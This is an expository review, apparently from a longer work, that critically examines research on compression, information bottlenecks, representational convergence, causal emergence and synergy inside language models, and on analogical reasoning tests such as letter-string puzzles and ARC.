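Researchers have also disputed the two phases. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that small networks trained on handwritten digits first fit their labels and then compress their inputs, and the theory held that compression made them generalize. As Conklin and colleagues recount, Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) found that networks can generalize without compression, and Saxe and colleagues (2019) found that the compression could come from the type of function the artificial neurons apply. Some of these functions level off for large inputs. As the weights grow during training, more activations pile up near the function's limits, where a measurement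 that sorts them into bins can no longer tell them apart.

That problem also applies to large models. A network with no random noise can preserve almost every detail of its input as tiny differences between activations, so the measured compression depends on how coarsely the estimator groups them. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases when they used 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when they used other texts. These results support the pattern, but they don't show that later layers can't use the details the estimator ignores.

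### Compression and performance in 47 models

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Using single tokens, they found these rank correlations with the average score:

| Measure | Correlation with score |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the input, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Information about the output, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people prefer | 0.76 |

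Better models tended to retain less about the token they had just read and more about its context. Information about the next token made no detectable difference by itself. The ratio predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, but not in following precise instructions (0.07).

If the 47 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio's correlation would run from about 0.27 to 0.70. The models come from only six families, so the true uncertainty is larger. Developers with more money and skill also tend to improve many things at once, any of which could raise both the ratio and the scores. Preference information was the best predictor, which suggests that what a model retains matters at least as much as how little it retains. However, this measure is hard to interpret because people often preferred an answer because it was correct.

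The word "optimal" is also too strong for this ratio. Conklin and colleagues could not calculate the true information-bottleneck limit for vocabularies as large as those of current models, so they used a simpler limit, at which input and output information are equal. When the future is uncertain, there may be no representation that can reach this simpler limit. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y matches it 90 per cent of the time. A representation that stores the toss has 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about Y, so its ratio of output to input information is 0.53. No representation can have a ratio above 0.64. A model's ratio could therefore be well below 1 even if the model retained nothing useless.

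The ratio can also be too high. Conklin and colleagues found that it came closer to 1 when they grouped activations by longer sequences. They think this is because the text before and after a position becomes more alike at that scale. But long sequences are rare, and if every sequence occurred only once, each group would contain a single list of activations. The two estimates would then be equal, and the ratio would be 1 for any model. Conklin and colleagues consider their estimates for up to three tokens reliable and those for four noisy, but rarity could explain part of the increase.

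These measurements mostly concern the current token and the three before it, which account for most of the information in the activations. A carry in addition, or the state of a game board, might occupy a few directions among thousands and barely affect an average over 100 random directions. The results are good evidence that some large models discard much of their input in favour of context, but they don't identify the remaining variables, so they can't show whether those variables screen off the rest.

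Estimating the dimension of the representations doesn't fill this gap. The usual estimates rise through the early layers, but Schulte and Rügamer's proof implies that the true dimension can't. Folding may explain the discrepancy. A thread wound into a tight ball looks three-dimensional if you sample only a few points on it, and one-dimensional once it is pulled straight. Similarly, the estimate could change because a layer has folded or unfolded the representation, even if the representation still depends on the same number of variables.

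### How people and models group concepts

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, report that language models compress more than people do, the opposite of what we might expect if models lacked compressed concepts. They used 1,049 words in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had judged how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a bat, which some people accepted as a bird of sorts.

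The researchers collected representations of the same words from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used an algorithm to sort each model's representations into as many groups as people had used. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' initial representations, before any context, and about 0.55 for their best layers.

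Scale mattered less than we might expect. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that processes text in both directions, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to the best layers of modern models. Simple statistics about which words occur together are evidently enough for a system to learn that robins belong with sparrows.

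The models were much worse at matching people's typicality ratings, with correlations below 0.2 for most of them. These figures come from the starting representations, so they may understate the information a model holds about robins once it has processed a sentence about them.

To compare how people and models trade compression against meaning, Shani and colleagues used a cost that adds two terms:

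L = I(X;C) + β × average squared distance of each item from the centre of its group

The first term measures how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. With eight words in two groups of four, learning the group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. Giving every word its own group would raise this to three bits. The second term penalises groups whose members are far apart, and β sets its weight. By this measure, the models' groups were closer to optimal than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

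Part of the models' advantage may be built into the comparison. The sorting algorithm, k-means, reduces the distances between items and the centres of their groups, which is exactly what the second term of the objective rewards. People did not form their categories to suit a network's representations. The objective also includes no outside task. An information bottleneck normally keeps whatever helps to predict some target Y, but here compactness replaces that target. Someone who wants to know which birds make good pets or which can fly needs distinctions that are lost in a compact group.

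This helps to reconcile the study with the view of Krakauer and colleagues that people do more with less. Keeping detail about each concept is compatible with having a few principles that apply to many. For example, a physicist can know a great deal about lamps and planets and still use one inverse-square law for both. Shani and colleagues measured how tightly models group words, which is a form of information compression, but emergent intelligence depends much more on the mechanism that uses those words.

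### Whether large models converge on one representation

Small networks that learned modular addition arrived at different representations of the same task. If large models instead arrived at the same representation, that would suggest that something in the world determines it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models are converging in this way. They regard images and text as projections of a common reality, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and expect networks trained on either to converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as they grow and train on more varied data.

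The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that larger models represent the same items more similarly, even when one model processes images and the other text. However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

One cause is width, the number of activations in each list. Suppose researchers compare two models on n items, and each model represents an item by d numbers. A popular score called centered kernel alignment runs from 0 to 1, but its value for unrelated representations grows with d/n. If all the numbers were random and independent, it would be about

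d / (n + d)

With 1,000 items, the similarity score is 0.2 for lists of 250 numbers and 0.8 for lists of 4,000. The wider models would look far more alike, even though none of the models contained any information.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have many more chances to get a high score by luck.

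Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs, so that a photograph of a dog might be matched with a caption about a bridge. They reshuffled and recalculated the score many times, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time. They counted similarity as real only if it exceeded what the shuffled data produced.

This correction removed most of the apparent convergence in scores that compare the whole arrangement of items. Convergence remained in a different kind of score, which finds the k nearest neighbours of each item in both models and counts how many the models share. Chance agreement for n items is k/(n − 1), or 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, regardless of the models' width. By this measure, image and text models still agreed significantly about which items are close together, but not about the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues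 therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other.

Philosophical objections go further. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues define the reality that models share as a probability distribution over events. The paper argues that representations can't converge on a distribution, because a distribution isn't itself a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that models converge on representations *of* the distribution, which seems to be what they mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the alignment comes from spurious correlations, and recommends testing what a representation enables a system to do.

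That recommendation also applies to the agreement that survived. Shared neighbours are fairly weak evidence of shared structure. Word2Vec and GloVe also place related words together, without doing anything we would call reasoning. Two models could both place 36 close to 37 even if one adds with a lookup table and the other with a rule.

### Short codes and short programs

A code can be short because it exploits frequencies or because it exploits a rule. The digits of π look random to anyone who counts them, yet a short program can print as many as we like. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that looks for such programs. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length |p| bits the weight

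2^(−|p|)

so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. No computer can carry this out exactly, but several researchers have argued that training a language model approximates it. If they were right, training would favour short mechanisms, and we would have a general reason to expect mechanism compression.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue against the view that these models estimate Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Next-token training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, and that objective does not favor shorter programs. More computation can improve the match but does not change the objective.

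They also tested 26 versions of models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits produced by a known set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. If a predictor mixes many methods and gives this code a weight of at least 0.10, its probabilities are never less than a tenth of the code's, so it can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three best levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. Others kept falling further behind.

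This is good evidence that the models don't behave like one particular kind of mixture, but much weaker evidence about what they contain. A model could compute sums with a short general procedure and still be bad at guessing which program produced a string of digits. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may learn algorithmic regularities or even carry out program-like procedures, and they object only to the claim that likelihood training amounts to Solomonoff induction. They also describe two recent AI systems, Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical, because they believe these systems build and test explicit models.

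The training objective doesn't guarantee short mechanisms. If they form, something else must cause them, such as the network's design or training settings like the weight decay that favoured the general procedure in modular addition.

### Whether compression amounts to understanding

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind today's language models, has similarly argued that a network can't predict text very well without learning about the world that produced it. For example, to predict the last page of a detective story, it has to work out who committed the crime.

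*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) treats compression and understanding as closely connected but distinct. Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring words, but would have learned nothing about planets. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes much of the subject predictable, and whatever is predictable doesn't need separate storage. They therefore regard compression as a by-product of understanding, or its "shadow".

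Queloz and Beckmann explain the simplicity of human understanding by its social uses. We rarely have time to watch people perform in enough situations to find out how reliable they are, so we look for signs of understanding instead. People have to show their understanding in conversation to earn trust, and convey it in a few words to teach it. Both favour a small number of principles that can be stated. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, and Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow.

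If understanding can be opaque, the enormous causal graphs inside language models would not be evidence against their understanding. Krakauer and colleagues would disagree, because they treat having a small set of reusable ideas as part of intelligence. Both views count brittleness against understanding, so on either one, a network trained on taxi routes whose routes fail after a single detour has not understood Manhattan.

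Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that limited memory also favours simplicity, and language models have limited memory too. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, so it could have stored at most a small fraction of its training text word for word. Yet it was the one model whose activations did not compress. This suggests that a shortage of parameters limits what a network can store but doesn't reliably simplify its representations of each new text.

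## Whether the whole network predicts more than its parts

A network can hold information in several ways. One neuron might hold a piece of information alone, many neurons might each hold a copy, or it might exist only in the neurons' joint activity. Estimates of how much information a model's activations retain don't distinguish these cases. Researchers who study complex systems use such differences to measure emergence. Some compare a detailed description of a system with a coarse-grained one, and others compare the whole system with its separate parts.

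### Effective information

Suppose an experimenter sets a system to a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely, and then observes the next state. Effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state gives about the next one:

EI = I(state set by the experimenter; next state)

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse-grained description can have more effective information than the detailed description it summarises. He calls this causal emergence.

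Consider a system with four states. A, B and C each lead to A, B or C with probability 1/3, and D always leads to D. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Starting from D removes all of it, but starting from A, B or C leaves three possibilities, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits:

EI(detailed) = 2 − ¾ × log₂ 3 = 0.81 bits

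Now merge A, B and C into one state, "not D". Each of the two remaining states always leads to itself, so if the experimenter sets each half the time,

EI(summary) = 1 bit

The gap widens in larger systems of this form. With eight states, seven of which lead to one another at random, the detailed description has just over half a bit of effective information, while the summary still has one bit. Other groupings can lower effective information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives an example in which one way of merging the states of a small on-off network raises it from 1.15 to 1.55, and another lowers it to 0.18.

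Hoel explains the gain by analogy with error-correcting codes. Someone sending messages by setting the state of the four-state system would do best to use only two signals, "D" and "not D", because the receiver can't tell whether the system started in A, B or C. The summary carries 1 bit per step, the most that any choice of signals could carry.

The obvious objection is that the experimenter changed the interventions along with the description. D was the starting state a quarter of the time in the first calculation and half the time in the second. If the interventions stay the same, the gain disappears:

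| How often the experimenter sets D | Detailed description | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In general, under the same interventions, a summary can't carry more information about its own future than the details carry about theirs.

*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's account, objects that interventions on his coarse-grained variables can be ambiguous. If two merged states have different effects, the effect of setting the merged state depends on which of them the system is in. Hoel's method averages their effects with equal weights. Suppose P leads to P or Q with equal probability, Q leads to P or Q with probability 0.4 each and to R with probability 0.2, and R always leads to R. Merging P and Q raises effective information from 0.73 to 0.76 bits. But only Q can lead directly to R, so predicting R still requires knowing whether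 the system is in P or Q. A gain in effective information therefore doesn't guarantee that the details can be ignored when making predictions, although they can be in the four-state example.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of uniform interventions and replaces effective information with measures of how reliably causes produce their effects and how specific those effects are. He also discards groupings that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics, which may exclude cases like P and Q. But he still gives every state at a given level of description equal weight. On one of his new measures, merging A, B and C raises the four-state system's score from 0.41 to 1, a larger gain than before.

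Applying this method to a language model would be very difficult. There are 15 ways to group four states and more than 51 trillion ways to group 20. The experimenter would also have to give equal weight to every possible state of the network, including a vast number of states that no text would ever produce.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Information decomposition starts from the parts of a system. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, it divides what the sources reveal about the target into four amounts. Redundant information is available from either source. Each source may also have unique information that the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from the two together. These amounts satisfy

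I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or. Two coins are tossed, and Y is 1 if they land differently and 0 if they match. After seeing one coin, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each coin alone carries 0 bits about Y. The two coins together determine Y, so they carry 1 bit. None of the four amounts can be negative, so the redundant and unique amounts must all be 0, and the synergistic information is 1 bit.

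| Target Y | From X₁ alone | From X₂ alone | From both | Type of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One coin toss that both sources record | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| The first of two separate tosses | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to X₁ |
| Whether two separate tosses differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

In most cases, three equations aren't enough to determine four unknowns, so researchers must also choose a formula for redundancy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) describe several formulas that rest on incompatible principles. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). If Y records two separate coin tosses, we would expect each toss to supply 1 bit of unique information. The formula instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although nothing has combined the tosses.

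### The Psi score and why it turns negative

The number of terms in a full decomposition grows so quickly that, according to Riedl and Rosas, it becomes intractable with six or more sources. Many researchers therefore use a shortcut called Psi:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σᵢ I(part i now; V next)

V is a summary of the whole system, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and the sum covers all the parts. If Ψ is positive, the summary predicts its own future better than the sum of what each part predicts.

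Large networks tend to have negative scores because their parts share information. Imagine a network of ten units, each of which holds two bits. The first bit is the same in every unit and never changes. The second looks random in any one unit, but the number of 1s among the ten second bits is either always even or always odd. Let V consist of the shared bit and this parity. V predicts its own next value perfectly, which is 2 bits. Each unit reveals the shared bit but nothing about the parity, so

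Ψ = 2 − 10 × 1 = −8

The parity is pure synergy, but the score is negative because it subtracts the shared bit ten times. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) proposes corrections for this repeated subtraction. The simplest adds back n − 1 times the information shared by all n parts, which here gives −8 + 9 = 1, the one bit of parity. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller groups of parts, but take more computation.

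*Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024) notes that a positive Ψ is sufficient for this kind of emergence, but that a score of zero or below doesn't rule it out. In large networks, researchers often look at whether the score rises or falls, which is also ambiguous. If nine of the ten units lost their copy of the shared bit, Ψ would rise from −8 to 1 with no change in synergy.

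### A synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used a method from brain research to measure synergy inside models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Luppi and colleagues had found that synergy in the human brain is concentrated in regions associated with complex thought, while redundancy dominates in regions that handle sensation and movement.

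The researchers gave each model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to imagining life underwater, and let it generate 100 tokens in response. At each token, they recorded the norm (overall size) of every attention head's output. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they did the same for "experts", subnetworks that each handle part of the model's work. For every pair of heads or experts, they estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next. They then ranked each head by average synergy and by average redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

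In all these models, the heads or experts in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were more redundant. Pythia-1B's developers released versions from throughout its training, and in these the pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it.

Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, more than adding it to random heads. Noise in the redundant heads had the smallest effect, as we would expect if other heads carried the same information.

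In the last experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model, while updating only half its attention heads. They trained the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy. The effect size (Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group) was about 1.4 against random heads and 5.0 against redundant heads. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

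With only five runs in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first effect runs from just above 0 to about 2.8. A g of 5.0 can reflect a modest difference in accuracy if runs of the same kind hardly vary. The researchers chose each reinforcement-learning run's best checkpoint using the same benchmark on which they reported its score, which probably made all the scores somewhat too high. They think synergy helped only under reinforcement learning because that method encourages generalization, whereas supervised training encourages memorization. This is plausible, but the two methods also used different training problems.

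A more serious difficulty is that the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers. Random heads are spread throughout the model and redundant heads are mostly near its ends, so damage to the middle layers might impair the model more for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers would help separate the effect of synergy from that of layer position.

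The measurements are also crude. They capture the size of a head's output but not its content, so a head that switched from representing Texas to representing California would look unchanged if its output stayed the same size. Testing heads in pairs also misses synergy that needs three or more. For example, if Y is 1 when an odd number of three fair coins land tails and 0 otherwise, the results of any two coins give no information about Y. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the activations and left out the layers between the attention layers, which contain many of a model's parameters.

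The result could also depend on the redundancy formula. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give one formula in their methods, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used another. Both formulas assign synergy to the record of two separate coin tosses, so two unrelated attention heads that each keep a steady level of activity might appear synergistic. The analysis is worth repeating with a formula that avoids this problem.

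The location of the core fits other evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found most of the features shared between languages in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gurnee and colleagues found concepts there that a model could use for several tasks. But the synergy ranking doesn't identify any such concept. It shows where heads vary together in a particular way, and a large set of heads could vary this way without computing a small set of variables.

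### Invariance before task structure in small recurrent networks

Rajpal and Goodman followed Ψ during training in much simpler networks that are not language models. Each has 500 units with fixed random connections, followed by a narrow trainable layer, the bottleneck. A final step uses the bottleneck's activations to predict the next value of a signal. The signals come from systems with three variables, such as the Lorenz attractor, a simple model of convection. The researchers rotated each system at random in a ten-dimensional space, so the network receives ten numbers that all depend on the same three variables.

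*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) reports that networks with a bottleneck predicted new rotations and even new systems, while networks without one fitted the training data but failed on both. The best bottleneck had ten units, the same as the number of inputs, but its activity varied mainly in three dimensions.

The researchers took these three dimensions as V and the 500 units as the parts. During training, prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ first dipped and then rose. After training, networks whose V predicted itself well tended to make smaller errors. Among networks with equally predictable V, errors were also smaller when individual units predicted V less well. The researchers interpret these results as an advantage for representations that are predictable and spread across many units, but say it is unclear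 whether such emergence is necessary for generalization.

They compare the dip and rise in Ψ to grokking. The resemblance is limited, because in their later experiments the error on new rotations and new systems fell steadily from the start, without the long delay of grokking.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, separate two types of compression. State-space compression means that the representation predicts its own future better than the individual units do, and they measure it by Ψ with a correction for information shared by pairs of units. Parameter-space compression means that networks built with different settings arrive at equivalent representations. They varied settings such as the strength of the random connections, and measured

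Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in the representation) / (information about the settings in the units' activity)

Λ is 1 when the representation contains no detectable information about which network produced it, and 0 when it contains as much as the units do.

Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 over training and was halfway there by about epoch 8. Ψ reached its lowest point around epoch 10 and recovered halfway only around epoch 40. So the representations became similar across networks about 30 epochs before most of the gain in self-prediction.

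To check how much of this depended on the task, the researchers trained other networks to predict scrambled or unrelated targets. Λ still rose to about 0.85, but Ψ dipped and never recovered. The early similarity between networks is therefore partly independent of what they are learning. Some of the similarity could also be trivial, because a representation that discarded all its input would score 1 by carrying no information about the settings. That can't explain the full result, since the original networks' representations matched the three true variables more closely as training went on.

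Corrected Ψ was negative throughout, as is usual with 500 units, so these results concern only how it changed. The researchers built the bottleneck into the network and chose three dimensions for V because they knew the answer. The experiments support the idea that a compact representation can help a network generalize, but they can't show that a language model, which has no such bottleneck, would form such a representation by itself.

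### Requiring synergy for emergence

Riedl and Rosas propose that AI researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They would apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI. One of their main examples is the synergistic core, which Rosas helped study.

They state synergy as a necessary condition but later treat it as sufficient. For instance, when they discuss people working with AI, they argue that unique and redundant information can't explain all of the improvement, and say that a positive remainder is exactly what the criterion requires.

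Like Krakauer and colleagues, Riedl and Rosas don't accept a high score, or a sudden rise in one, as proof of emergence. Both groups look for a relation between a system's parts and its behaviour as a whole. Riedl and Rosas say their approach complements accounts based on coarse-graining. But a system can meet one criterion and not the other, because synergy concerns how information is spread, while coarse-graining concerns how much detail a description needs.

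In addition modulo 113, knowing only one of the two numbers leaves all 113 answers equally likely, so each number alone carries 0 bits about the answer. Together they carry log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, all of it synergistic. This is the most synergy possible between input and answer, and it is the same whether a network looks up the answer among 12,769 stored sums or computes it with a few angles. But only the network that computes the answer has a short description of the kind that Krakauer and colleagues require.

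Coarse-graining can also occur without synergy. Suppose ten neurons in an adding network each hold a complete copy of the carry. The carry is a coarse-grained variable, but the neurons have no synergistic information about it because any one of them is enough to determine it. If we instead treat the two units digits as the parts, they have at least 0.42 bits of synergy about whether there is a carry, so whether we find synergy depends on which parts we choose. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine the parts, the target or the timescale, and they recommend checking whether a result holds under other choices.

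Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that effective information, synergy and other measures can rank the same system differently. They define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen coarse-graining, so anyone claiming emergence has to specify both.

Riedl and Rosas also predict that during grokking, redundancy dominates while a network memorizes and synergy abruptly takes over when it generalizes. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, however, the general procedure formed gradually, long before performance jumped. If synergy among the network's units tracks that procedure, it should rise gradually too. Alternatively, synergy might be high from the beginning, because even a memorized modular sum depends on both numbers together.

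Synergy doesn't ensure success at a task either. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups showed synergy even without special instructions, but neither synergy nor redundancy by itself predicted how well a group did. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, with agents that shared a goal but played different roles.

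A system may meet both criteria and still have no intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues use the calculator as an example of capability without intelligence, yet it meets both criteria because its adding circuit combines digits synergistically and passes on a carry.

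## Transfer, analogy and the cost of learning something new

Krakauer and colleagues don't count a calculator as intelligent because it can't change its own rules to suit a new problem. A tester can look for that ability without examining the system's internals. Behaviour can't establish that a network contains a coarse-grained representation, but a short general procedure should be much easier to adapt than a stored table, so how easily a network adapts is some evidence of which it uses.

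Suppose we switch to writing numbers with only the digits 0 to 7, so that a column carries at 8 instead of 10. Someone who adds with the column rule has to relearn at most 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 small sums. If they work out each carry from a threshold, they only have to change that threshold from 10 to 8. A system that relies on a table of three-digit sums would need 512 × 512 = 262,144 new entries.

A compressed procedure should also work when a problem changes in ways that don't affect its structure, such as new symbols or a different layout. Neither test is conclusive. A model could pass by using a separate procedure for each of the many number systems it had practised in training, or fail despite having a good general procedure because it misread the new symbols. People also often fail to transfer what they know, as Kilov emphasises, so any test needs a human comparison.

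### Letter strings and altered alphabets

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l changes to i j k m.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave these puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students in 2023. Some versions doubled the letters of the target, reversed them or put an x after each one. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that it appeared to have an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

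The ordinary alphabet appears so often in text that a model could solve many of these puzzles by continuing familiar sequences. So Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet and included the new order in the prompt. One shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then f z t n should change to f z t j, because j follows n in the new order. A model that fell back on the ordinary alphabet would answer f z t o. Hodel and West also used steps of two letters, which would make the answer f z t r. GPT-3 did worse on the altered puzzles.

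Lewis and Mitchell tested 263 people and three GPT models on puzzles using the ordinary alphabet and altered versions of it, in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters were moved or the letters were replaced with other symbols. On simple puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high with the altered alphabets, while the models' fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on complicated puzzles, where people and models both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

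Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet require the solver to count positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly, so a model could understand the analogy and still miscount. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, which it mostly used to find the letters' positions. Its accuracy on 120 puzzles didn't differ significantly from people's, whereas GPT-4 without programs did much worse. When the version with programs was right, it usually explained the rule correctly.

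This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the relation in an unfamiliar alphabet, but weaker evidence that counting was the only obstacle, because the two versions of GPT-4 also received different prompts. Webb and colleagues told the version without programs to give only its answer, while the version with programs usually reasoned in writing first. Either the programs or the written reasoning could have produced the improvement.

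Two of Lewis and Mitchell's results are also hard to explain by counting. The models they tested could usually name the letter before or after a given letter in an altered alphabet, although a whole puzzle can require several such steps. The models did much worse on digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with one missing, when the gap was not in the bottom right corner, while people did equally well wherever it was. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models.

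The GPT models in this dispute are now several generations old, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out prompts that encourage step-by-step reasoning. Later results are mixed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a test that required transferring a relation between words to meaningless strings. Claude 3 performed as well as people, but two other models did not.

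*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) examined Llama-3.1 70B, an open model whose accuracy also fell as the alphabet departed from its usual order. The researchers extracted concept vectors, patterns of activation meant to represent an idea such as "next", from puzzles with different alphabets and from other tasks that ask for the next item in a list. If all these tasks shared one representation of "next", its similarity across tasks should have declined gradually as the alphabet became more shuffled. The researchers found no such decline. This is some evidence against the model reusing one representation, but the prompts also differed in other ways. For example, the letter puzzles spelled out the alphabet, which may have changed the vectors.

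A model can also fail an analogy despite getting part of the procedure right. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on changes such as b c d to a c d, where the first letter moves back by one. After two examples, a Gemma model copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time but got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time. It apparently identified what to copy but failed to find the preceding letter of the alphabet. An overall score would count these answers as failures of analogy, which is the kind of mistake Webb and colleagues warned about.

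### Right answers and the rules behind them

A model can also get an analogy right for the wrong reason. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of puzzles in the same format, grouped by concepts such as inside and outside.

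Beger and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, asked models to solve ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule for each. With grids given as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to fit the examples. With grids given as images, the models got far fewer answers right, but many of their stated rules still captured the intended concept. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text and understated it on images. Stated rules are imperfect evidence, because a model can describe one procedure and use another, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition.

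*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can also define the rule, classify examples by it, generate new examples, edit examples and apply the rule in reverse. A model with one compact representation of the rule should be able to use it for all five tasks. The table gives percentages for 400 public puzzles that the researchers ran twice, with each model set to low reasoning effort.

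| Model | Correct answer grid | Correct definition | All five further tests | All five, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 37.6 | 30.2 |

All three models passed the full set of tests far less often than they produced the right grid. They did about as well at reversing the rule as they did on the original puzzles, and worst at defining the rule or classifying examples. On a second set of puzzles, P-ARC, GPT-5.4 produced the right grid 31 per cent of the time and passed all five tests 6 per cent of the time.

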